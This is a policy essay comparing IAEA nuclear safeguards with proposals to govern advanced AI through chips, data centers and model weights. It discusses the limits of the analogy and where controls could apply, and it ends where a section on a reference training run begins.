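# Can AI be safeguarded like nuclear material? Fissile material, copyable models, and the role of chips and data centers

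## How nuclear safeguards work and how AI models are made

Nuclear safeguards are the measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization, uses to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the uranium and plutonium they find in its plants. They also seal containers, install cameras and take samples for laboratory analysis. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to agency figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

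The nuclear safeguards system has become a reference point for people who want international controls on advanced AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the history of nuclear inspection for lessons that an AI treaty could use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that AI will probably need an international body with functions like the IAEA's. The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors monitor a metal, while a trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Many proposals therefore put the controls on the specialized chips and data centers that make and run models. How well that could work depends on the details of both nuclear safeguards and AI development, beginning with what nuclear inspectors guard and why.

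### Uranium, plutonium and the path to a bomb

Nuclear bombs and power reactors both use fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom into two lighter nuclei, releasing energy and one or more further neutrons. Under the right conditions, those neutrons split other nuclei in a self-sustaining chain reaction. The most important atoms for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The numbers distinguish isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. For safeguards, fissile material means uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, especially highly enriched uranium, and plutonium separated from used reactor fuel.

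Uranium is present in almost all rock, soil and water, but not in a form that will explode. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, classifies uranium as low-enriched if that share is between 0.7 and 20 percent, and as highly enriched if it is 20 percent or more. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is typically enriched to 90 percent or more. The 20 percent line is partly a convention. The guide cites independent analysis suggesting that uranium somewhat below it could also be used in a weapon, in larger amounts.

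Enrichment is difficult because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by their slight difference in mass. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning rotor in which the heavier molecules of a uranium gas drift outward. Each centrifuge changes the proportions only a little, so the gas has to pass through a long series of them. A commercial plant built to make reactor fuel can, after some rearrangement, make bomb material, which is a problem for inspectors. Enrichment is also easy to reverse, since an operator can dilute highly enriched uranium with natural uranium and burn the result in a power station.

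Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it remains mixed into the spent fuel. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and extracts the plutonium. This is easier in principle than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated chemically, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. Weapons-grade plutonium is more than 93 percent plutonium-239. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors is less pure, but the Union of Concerned Scientists stresses that it would still make a devastating bomb.

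Two routes lead from uranium ore to a weapon. On the uranium route, a mill concentrates the mined ore, a conversion plant turns the concentrate into gas, an enrichment plant enriches it, and a workshop shapes the highly enriched metal into the core of the bomb. On the plutonium route, the uranium is made into fuel and used in a reactor, then reprocessed to extract plutonium for the workshop. Both routes require large, unusual industrial plants between the mine and the workshop.

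Those plants, not the bomb's design, have been the main obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), a research institute in Washington, judged that most states could draw up an early bomb design, and noted that American college students had produced plausible ones from unclassified information. Decades earlier, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, had hired physicists to assess how hard it would be for another country to build a bomb. Live Science's *Why It's So Hard to Make Nuclear Weapons*, which describes that project, also says that weapons-grade uranium is difficult to acquire.

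The fullest assessment is *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for the US Congress in 1993. The office called the difficulty of getting fissile material the "greatest single obstacle" for most countries. It estimated that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million, and that a larger secret program would cost 10 to 50 times as much with no assurance of success. It considered design a smaller obstacle, but not a trivial one. A bomb yields nothing unless a critical mass of material comes together with enough speed and precision, and much of what the nuclear powers learned from decades of testing remains secret. But a determined state can reconstruct a good deal of that knowledge with time and money.

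The Office of Technology Assessment concluded from this that controls should focus on the steps that are slow or hard to master without outside help, with little effort spent on steps that rely on widely available equipment and know-how. It therefore thought strict limits on supercomputer exports would be of minimal importance, because nobody needs a supercomputer to design a first-generation bomb.

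### The legal frame

According to a 2021 booklet from the US Department of Energy, the IAEA's Statute charges it with spreading the peaceful uses of atomic energy and authorizes it to administer safeguards. The agency inspects but has no force of its own. It describes its safeguards as a confidence-building measure, an early warning, and a trigger for responses by other parties.

The obligation to accept inspection comes mainly from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968 (text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office). Members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states, and they agree not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members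 agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, all members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left. Members meet every few years to review the treaty. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the latest meeting deadlocked over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 meetings deadlocked over other regional disputes.

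Each non-nuclear-weapon state carries out its promise through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency's template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. Its objective is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means moving a controlled item from its declared place or use to a forbidden one. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. The main method is material accountancy, which compares the recorded stock with what inspectors physically find. Seals and cameras supplement it.

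Iraq exposed a gap in these agreements. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had built an extensive secret weapons program, partly near the open research sites that the IAEA was safeguarding (Office of Technology Assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1995). Inspectors had been checking what Iraq declared, and it had not declared the program. To address this gap, the IAEA's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must provide information about, and access to, every part of its fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste. It must also admit inspectors at short notice to any building on a nuclear site, let them take environmental samples at places it has not declared, and report on its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment.

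According to the IAEA, the Protocol is voluntary, but a state with a comprehensive agreement that adopts it has to accept all of it. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, 144 of which also had an Additional Protocol. Even when a state has both, the agency is slow to conclude that all its nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. For 2024, it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both.

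The five nuclear-weapon states are largely outside this system because the NPT does not oblige them to accept safeguards. All five have signed what the IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework* lists as voluntary offer agreements. Under these, the agency may apply safeguards to civilian material at selected facilities, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. Gomes cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in the United States and about 15 percent in China. The countries that an AI inspectorate would most need to inspect are therefore nuclear-weapon states that have never had to open all their nuclear material to the IAEA. The United States does have some experience of intrusive inspection. Under later arms treaties, as Baker describes, Washington and Moscow sent inspectors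 to each other's weapons sites to check declared numbers and types of weapons, but the inspectors did not try to account for every kilogram of material.

### The tasks of a safeguards system

Applying the legal texts involves a series of practical jobs. They are presented in this order because most depend on the ones before them, though the IAEA does not divide its own work in exactly this way.

1. Choose the controlled item. Nobody can watch everything that goes into a bomb. The IAEA watches uranium and plutonium, and concentrates on the stages where the material is closest to use in a weapon. Ore in a mine falls outside its accounts.
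2. Set the amount that matters. Measurements are never exact, and inspectors need to know how large a shortfall would be dangerous.
3. Keep an inventory. Each state runs its own accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA tests them with independent measurements. Between visits, seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken record of where an item is and that it is unchanged.
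4. Watch transfers. States notify the IAEA when material crosses a border, so that what leaves one country's books turns up in another's.
5. Find undeclared sites. A perfect inventory of the declared plants gives no protection against a secret one. Here the agency relies on tips from national intelligence services, satellite images, environmental samples and its own analysis.
6. Check declared sites. Inspectors confirm that a plant has the layout its designers reported and does the work its operator claims.
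7. Protect the product. Thieves may want the material as much as governments do. Guarding it is each state's own responsibility, and the IAEA can advise but has no authority over how a state does it.
8. React in time. An alarm is useful only if it leaves governments time to act before the bomb exists. If the IAEA's board finds that it cannot verify that a state has diverted nothing, it can take the matter to the United Nations Security Council.

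Baker finds that the strongest version of this system, which combines comprehensive agreements with Additional Protocols, has had no known major failure, while the earlier version repeatedly missed secret facilities. That record is encouraging, but Baker also says uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track, partly because they are scarce in usable form and give off radiation.

### From the chip factory to the running model

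A modern AI model is an artificial neural network, in effect a very long calculation that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The calculation depends on the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three technical inputs to making a model: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", with skilled people to bring them together. Data and algorithms are information, while compute comes from physical hardware.

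AI models depend on physical hardware, starting with chips. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors, which were originally designed to draw images on a screen but are also suited to doing many simple calculations at once. A few companies dominate the key steps of designing chips, fabricating them and building the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The finished chips go into servers in data centers. To train one of the most advanced models, a developer links thousands of chips or more to work as a single machine, with enough power and cooling to run them.

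Training produces the weights. For a language model, it starts with roughly random weights and an enormous collection of text. The chips run a passage through the network to predict the next fragment of text, then compare the prediction with the fragment that actually follows. They calculate whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the error, and adjust each weight slightly in that direction. After a vast number of these steps, each on a new batch of text, the network predicts text well and has learned much of what the text contains, including grammar, facts, and ways of solving problems. Developers usually then train the model further, on chosen examples and by rewarding good answers, to make it a useful assistant.

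A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The total grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of times the developer reuses it. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak performance of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Analysts can use it to add up the capacity of chips of different makes and generations.

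FLOP measures the computation done, and H100e measures the capacity to do it. At its peak, an H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. A data center with 1,000 H100e running at that peak for one day would perform about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP (10^15 operations, times 1,000 chips, times 86,400 seconds). A center with 100 H100e would need ten days to reach the same total. Real training runs achieve only part of the peak, so they take longer than this, but fewer chips can still do the same work over more days.

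When training ends, the developer stores the weights as a file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The file holds the full result of the chips, electricity and months of work used in training, so anyone who has it can run the model without repeating the training.

Running the finished model is called inference. An operator loads the weights into the memory of some chips, which then compute a reply to the user's request one fragment at a time. Inference often uses the same kind of hardware as training, but running a single copy of a model takes far less of it. A company with many customers runs many copies at once. It usually keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers send requests over a network, so it can refuse a customer or watch for abuse. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, loses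 that control once the weights are published. Gomes defines open-weight models as those that third parties can run and adapt without further dependence on the provider. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free software let people run compressed versions of some of them on consumer computers, where no cloud company could monitor their use.

### Where the comparison strains

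Nuclear accounts can balance because uranium and plutonium can be used up, and whatever remains is in one place at a time. A reactor consumes its fuel, and under the IAEA's 1972 template, safeguards on a batch of material end once the agency determines that the state has consumed it, diluted it beyond any relevant use, or made it practically irrecoverable. If a kilogram of plutonium is moved from a store to a secret workshop, the store is a kilogram short, and careful measurement may detect the loss.

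Unlike nuclear material, a file of weights is not used up when it is run, and copying it leaves the original in place. If an employee sent a model's weights abroad overnight, an inspector checking the developer's inventory the next morning would find the file complete and unaltered, and the accounts would balance. Economists call such goods non-rivalrous, because one person's use takes nothing away from another's. Sastry and colleagues apply the term to data, algorithms and trained models, and regard all three as inherently hard to control. A chip shipped to a forbidden buyer, by contrast, is missing from the rack it came from, and their case for governing AI through its hardware starts from that difference.

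## Choosing what to control: which part of AI corresponds to fissile material

Fissile material is the obvious thing for nuclear safeguards to control, because a state cannot build a bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are hard to produce, few plants make them, and inspectors can weigh them. They also leave physical traces. Afina and Lewis (2023) note in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that routine inspections can detect even the tiniest amounts and so expose secret work. Nobody can copy the material, since producing a second kilogram takes about as much work as the first.

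Nothing in AI development has all six of these properties. Controls could apply to model weights, algorithms and know-how, data, chips, data centers, or chipmaking equipment, but each falls short on different properties.

### Six candidates

Model weights are the part of AI closest to the harm, because a criminal who wants a model's help with cyberattacks needs the weights, or access to somebody else's copy, but doesn't need the original training text. The weights of an advanced model are also very hard to produce the first time. They resemble fissile material in both respects, but they can be copied, which makes any count meaningless, and a drive that holds them is physically indistinguishable from one that holds films.

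Algorithms and know-how are the methods and code that turn data and computation into a model, along with the skill of the people who use them. They matter a great deal. Sastry and colleagues point out that the Transformer, a 2017 network design that made training much more efficient, came from researchers who had about as much data and compute as their predecessors. An inspector watching hardware would have had no reason to notice the advance. Anyone can copy a method from a published paper, but skill spreads more slowly because people carry it with them.

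Data is no easier to control. Much of the text in training sets comes from the public internet, and developers pay people to label or grade more text, so a developer who lacks one data set can often gather a substitute.

Chips are physical objects, so they cannot be copied the way a model can. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute because it is detectable, quantifiable and excludable (a supplier can keep somebody from using it), and because its supply chain is very concentrated. Large installations are detectable because their thousands of chips draw a lot of power, but a single chip in a crate is harder to find at a port than uranium because it gives off no radiation.

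Data centers are large, produce a lot of heat and use a lot of electricity, and inspectors can visit them. But many companies in many countries build them, mostly for ordinary business, and a data center becomes an AI facility only when someone installs the right chips. Developers have also begun to spread training across distant sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep pace with the most advanced work.

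Chip-making equipment has the fewest producers of all. A government that blocks the sale of a lithography machine prevents the chips that machine would have printed, but every chip already in a data center keeps working.

| Item | Hard to produce | Few producers | Countable | Physically detectable | Impossible to copy | Necessary for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium, plutonium | Yes | Yes | Yes, by weight | Yes, by radiation and traces | Yes | Yes, one or the other |
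| Model weights | Yes, the first time | Only for the strongest models | No | No | No | Yes |
| Algorithms and know-how | Varies | No | No | No | No, but skill spreads slowly | Yes, with substitutes |
| Data | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes, with substitutes |
| AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, by unit | Only in large groups | Yes | To train large models; far fewer to run one |
| Data centers | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, by size, power and heat | Yes | For most large training runs |
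| Chip-making equipment | Yes | Yes, one maker at some steps | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only for new chips |

Chips pass more of these tests than anything else in AI that directly affects training. Their weak point is the last column, because someone who already has the weights no longer needs most of the chips. Small specialized models are another gap. Sastry and colleagues warn that some could be dangerous, for instance in military use, but need too little compute to be caught by controls on large installations.

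### Training as enrichment

Sastry and colleagues compare the production of enriched uranium and AI models in an appendix on compute and uranium. Mining yields yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, and enrichment turns it into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. For AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which may fall below or above a chosen level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could monitor both. Quality can also be measured in both, by enrichment level for uranium and by operations per watt for chips.

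In this comparison, chips correspond to yellowcake, the input to the decisive step. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that the fit is inexact. A chip carries out the process, and the material it processes is data. A single chip therefore resembles a centrifuge, and a data center resembles an enrichment plant.

The units of measurement fit this corrected version of the analogy well. Engineers rate a centrifuge by its separative work per year, a measure of the effort that goes into separating isotopes (Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp, Physics Today, 2008). Analysts rate a chip by its operations per second. Enrichment capacity determines a state's breakout time, the minimum time it needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, much as the number of chips determines the minimum time for a training run.

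But if chips correspond to centrifuges, a chip register would copy a patchier part of the nuclear system than material accountancy, in which the IAEA tracks quantities of uranium and plutonium. Governments monitor the centrifuge trade mainly through export controls, and only states that have accepted the Additional Protocol must report on making and exporting such equipment.

In this analogy, model weights correspond to enriched uranium, because they are the product of training and a user needs them to do harm. But weights, unlike enriched uranium, are easy to copy, which makes them among the hardest items to inspect even though they most deserve an inspector's attention.

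Enrichment obeys a conservation law that has no counterpart in training. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, so a plant can make at most about 7.8 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium from it (7 divided by 0.9). In practice it makes less, because some uranium-235 leaves with the waste. An inspector who knows how much uranium went in can therefore calculate the most that could have come out. For AI, the number of chips and how many days they ran limit the size of a training run, but not the number of copies of the model that can be made afterwards. The chips can also be used for another run, whereas the uranium feed is used up.

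Sastry and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the comparison. Enriched uranium has so few uses that an inspector can guess what a buyer intends, while a capable model can serve almost any purpose. Nuclear inspectors also match radiation readings to the precise properties of uranium and plutonium, which doesn't work for chips. The appendix presents nuclear controls as a proof of concept. Governments have tracked a dangerous and sought-after technology across the world for decades, with a low rate of proliferation and no nuclear terrorism, and Sastry and colleagues think the controls probably contributed to that record.

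### Blueprints, centrifuges and weights

Nuclear information is as easy to copy as any other information, and some of it has spread widely. Sastry and colleagues argue that this did not wreck nuclear controls because information alone was often not enough to build a bomb. They cite two works from 2014. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* stresses the difficulties of expertise and organization, but it is about biological weapons, so it applies to the nuclear case only indirectly. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, a study of centrifuge programs, partly counts against their argument.

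The career of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, is evidence for both sides. Khan worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, and copied its centrifuge designs. Back in Pakistan, he used the copies and some European contacts to build the plant that made the uranium for the country's first bomb. He later sold old centrifuge parts and blueprints on the black market. According to Physics Today, Iran and Libya bought from him, but Iraq declined because it feared a sting operation.

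The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) shows how little Libya got for the money it spent on its nuclear program. Libya began centrifuge work in the early 1980s with a foreign expert, who left in 1992 without having produced a working machine. Around 1990 it paid Khan for design information that its officials judged poor value. In 1997 Khan's network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, but Libya did not complete a successful test of a single machine until 2000. It then ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. The components that began to arrive in quantity in December 2002 included no rotating parts. By then the network had also supplied documents on how to design and manufacture a bomb. Libya renounced the program a year later, saying that it had never enriched any uranium, and the IAEA concluded that the country lacked the ability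 to design or make weapon components.

Part of what Libya lacked was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a job and rarely write down. Iran had the same problem even though it had all the materials it needed for centrifuges. A significant number of its machines lost their balance and "turned to powder," in the words of the head of its atomic energy organization, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. At first, the engineers didn't know why. The CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor* describes an older case in which physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but only people who had already built one managed to build another elsewhere.

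Kemp accepts that skill and organization matter, but thinks the technical barrier itself has mostly gone. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and Kemp thinks nearly all states could build it without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that a study of 21 centrifuge programs showed the barrier fading in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research program at all remained hard, and that seems to be why Libya and possibly Iraq failed. Milan's blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's description of a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run off a single diesel generator, and cost perhaps as little as $20 million in 2014. The Office of Technology Assessment's figure of $200 million, two decades earlier, was for a whole route to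 the bomb, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable, but the cost has clearly fallen.

If Kemp is right, hardware controls alone do not explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and several, including Italy and Sweden, never went on to build weapons. Kemp argues that most governments value their ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation more than a bomb they do not urgently need, and that norms against the weapon also help. Advocates of chip controls cannot count on similar restraint, because few governments are reluctant to have advanced AI and companies make money by spreading it.

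Even so, a centrifuge blueprint saves its owner only part of the work. Each new owner still has to build the centrifuges and run them on uranium long enough to produce material for a bomb, and either step may fail or attract attention. A file of model weights saves nearly all the work, even for someone with only moderate machine-learning expertise, and Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to this. For a comparable case, Khan would have had to sell enriched uranium that every customer could duplicate at home. The defense analyst Paul Scharre told CyberScoop that it takes only one person to leak a model.

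The IAEA has faced a smaller version of this problem. Much of the sensitive information from Khan's network, including some on weapon design, existed in electronic form, which the agency called a matter of serious concern. Its inspectors could still monitor the uranium. After a model's weights leak, the only physical thing left to monitor is the hardware that runs them, which gives some control over how many copies can run. A small group with one server can run a few copies, but a government that wants to run hundreds of thousands still needs data centers full of chips. Controlling hardware after a leak would do very little to prevent harms that a single copy could cause, such as advice on making a weapon.

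### Few suppliers, for now

Fewer companies make advanced chips than nuclear equipment, which makes chips easier to control in this respect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, coordinates controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear-weapon uses. Sastry and colleagues cite between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of these goods, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

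Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, name the companies that matter most: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which dominates production of the most advanced chips; ASML, the Dutch firm whose lithography machines TSMC depends on; and Nvidia, which dominates chip design. Only ASML makes the best of these machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Ansari adds that in 2023 only Samsung and Intel competed with TSMC in cutting-edge logic chips. Because so few factories make advanced chips, a register that started there could record nearly every one when it is made. Nuclear inspectors have never had that advantage with centrifuges, which many countries learned to build for themselves.

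Horowitz and Kahn argue that the lead held by firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary, because Chinese companies have every incentive to catch up and slightly less advanced expertise is already spreading fast. Smugglers have also gotten chips past even tight export controls.

Ansari's April 2026 survey includes differing assessments of China's progress. Shrivastava describes Chinese manufacturing as generations behind in key areas such as EUV lithography. Cheung reports that some chips made in China approach parity with recent Western designs, and that Chinese models perform competitively within months of the leading American releases. According to Belfield, experts think real independence remains years if not decades away. These claims conflict less than they seem to, since a Chinese chip may come close to a Western design while its maker still lacks the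 best lithography machines. How well a control system works depends on how many good chips a country can produce without any supplier that takes part in the controls, and one impressive chip is not enough to establish that number.

The history of the centrifuge is an imperfect warning for chip controls. The amount of enrichment a bomb requires does not change, so a 1960s centrifuge design is still good enough, and ordinary manufacturing eventually became capable of producing it. The best chips keep improving, which makes it harder for a latecomer to catch up. But a latecomer does not need to match the best chips if a larger number of weaker ones can finish the same training run, and the compute needed for a given capability has been falling.

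Export controls may even speed up a rival's own innovation. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls have this effect, while lax ones let evasion continue. Even without this effect, time is short, because many proposals for an AI treaty depend on features that chip makers would have to build into the hardware, such as a tamper-resistant meter of computation. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such features would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the new chips to users would take four more years. Work that began in 2026 would put enough of these chips into use between about 2031 and 2034, and only if the companies whose cooperation it requires still dominated the market.

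Concentration also creates a political problem. The IAEA inspects states with their consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Some proposals would let chip-producing countries disable chips remotely. Ansari expects importing countries to resist that power over their infrastructure.

### The case for and against the comparison

Some of the best-known advocates of a nuclear model run AI companies. Horowitz and Kahn recount that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, cited the IAEA as an example to guide AI, and that Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency of the same stature. Academic work has followed, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects ranging from the first attempts to control nuclear technology to domestic safety rules.

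Hatz's main finding is that several uses of nuclear history do not depend on AI being much like nuclear technology. Some scholars borrow concepts. For example, one group has adapted nuclear deterrence theory into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any state from trying to gain dominance. Others look for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to make the American lead permanent. Nuclear history also makes drastic ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

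The way Hatz chose the works favors this finding. The review left out writing that doesn't engage closely with a nuclear case and writing that makes no recommendations for AI. Authors who think the comparison is worthless are likely to fall into one of those groups. Hatz does describe their objections, including those of Klyman and Piliero (2024), who stress in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI is a general-purpose technology and that private actors play a large part in developing it. Even if the analogy provides useful concepts and warnings, determining whether inspectors could safeguard chips requires the closer likeness.

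Baker asks whether AI inspections would face worse difficulties than those that nuclear inspections overcame, and considers secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent. The analysis covers only the training of models on very large numbers of specialized chips, with verification mechanisms on the chips themselves. Developers would have to reveal where their data centers are, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and Washington and Moscow even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Rough calculations suggest that direct inspection costs would be similar to those of nuclear safeguards or lower, provided that developers could not evade the rules by using ordinary consumer chips. Baker also observes that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, so it would be normal for AI inspections to start modestly.

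This argument holds only under demanding conditions. Somebody first has to invent secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing trade secrets. Baker also grants that governments currently treat AI security as a low priority and would probably accept less intrusion for it than they did for nuclear weapons.

Critics of controlling hardware point out that AI chips have many ordinary uses. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, while AI has applications in almost every sector. Ansari regards Mueller's version of this objection as the strongest skeptical position in the literature. Mueller argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so governing it as a general capability would mean controlling all distributed computing, which is hopeless. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale AI compute and computing unrelated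 to AI. This would exclude gamers and university laboratories, but it doesn't resolve the objection for big data centers, where most of the work is also legitimate.

Nuclear inspectors face this problem too. According to Physics Today, a centrifuge plant that fuels a single commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year, so the IAEA inspects such plants while they operate. The problem is harder with AI because there is so much commercial activity and so many companies would want an exemption.

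Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, raises a different objection, about what inspectors can measure. An IAEA inspector can count centrifuges and measure the proportions of isotopes in a sample without being able to build a bomb. Tests of an AI model can show that it is able to do something dangerous, but they cannot prove that it is unable to. This is a problem for one of Baker's example rules, under which training would stop once a model's offensive cyber abilities reached a set level on an objective benchmark. A model could score below that level and still have the abilities. Baker also mentions rules triggered by the amount of compute in a training run. Those avoid the problem, but inspectors would then measure danger only indirectly. A very large training run means only that a model might be very capable, whereas an enrichment level of 90 percent means that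 uranium is fit for a bomb.

Controlling AI also requires political will. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argues that states act together only once they agree that a threat is real and agree on what it is, and that nobody had yet established credible ways AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis wrote in the same month that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what nuclear weapons do.

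Nuclear history only partly supports this argument. The IAEA's powers grew over decades and in response to crises, as when Iraq's secret program prompted the Additional Protocol, so countries did not have to agree on everything at the start. But tightening nuclear rules after a failure could still work, because inspectors could find and remove the equipment in Iraq. Tightening rules after model weights leak would not bring the copies back. Sastry and colleagues therefore want controls in place before dangerous weights become widely available, which would require governments to act before a leak convinces them that controls are needed.

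Among the critics, Afina and Lewis suggest a body like the US Food and Drug Administration for the release of AI products, and an international body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to gather evidence. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards organizations such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. These bodies would suit companies that want permission to sell a product or need their systems to work across borders. But they would do little about a government that trains a forbidden model in secret, which is the kind of cheating safeguards are meant to catch.

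Horowitz and Kahn also object that even one old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might change this by giving its first owner a lasting lead, but they consider the idea unproven. The difference affects how inspection systems are designed. Nuclear inspectors can measure a loss against the amount of material needed for one bomb. Chips and training runs have no such natural unit, so whoever writes the rules has to choose a number and justify it.

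## Setting the amount that matters

### The IAEA's figures

The IAEA has used the same significant quantities since the 1970s. The significant quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium, and for highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of metal at 90 percent enrichment. For material that a state would still have to enrich, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The agency plans inspections around these amounts, visiting a store with several significant quantities more often than one with a fraction of one, and measuring enough items to have a good chance of noticing if a whole significant quantity is missing.

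The numbers go back to a 1967 report by a group of experts for the United Nations Secretary-General. The group estimated how much material a country would need for a first bomb, including what it would unavoidably lose while making and machining the metal. A significant quantity therefore differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. A bare sphere of weapons-grade plutonium becomes critical at around 10 kilograms, and one of highly enriched uranium at around 50. Designers can use less by surrounding the metal with a shell that reflects neutrons back into it, and by compressing it with explosives. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

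Critics think the figures are too high. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the mid-1990s that a skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kilogram of plutonium, and that the IAEA should cut its threshold to roughly an eighth of its current level. The US Department of Energy has declassified the statement that 4 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a weapon. If so, a state could divert enough for a bomb and still stay well under the amount that inspectors plan to detect. But a first-time bomb maker may well choose a design that wastes material. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, or two significant quantities. A lower threshold would also require more inspections and more precise measurements, which member states would have to pay for.

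After eighty years of weapons design, the IAEA and its critics differ by only a factor of about eight on how much material a bomb requires. No design will make a bomb from ten grams of plutonium. The IAEA can therefore leave its figures unchanged for half a century without their becoming outdated, and critics can at most say that the figures were wrong from the start.

### A reference training run

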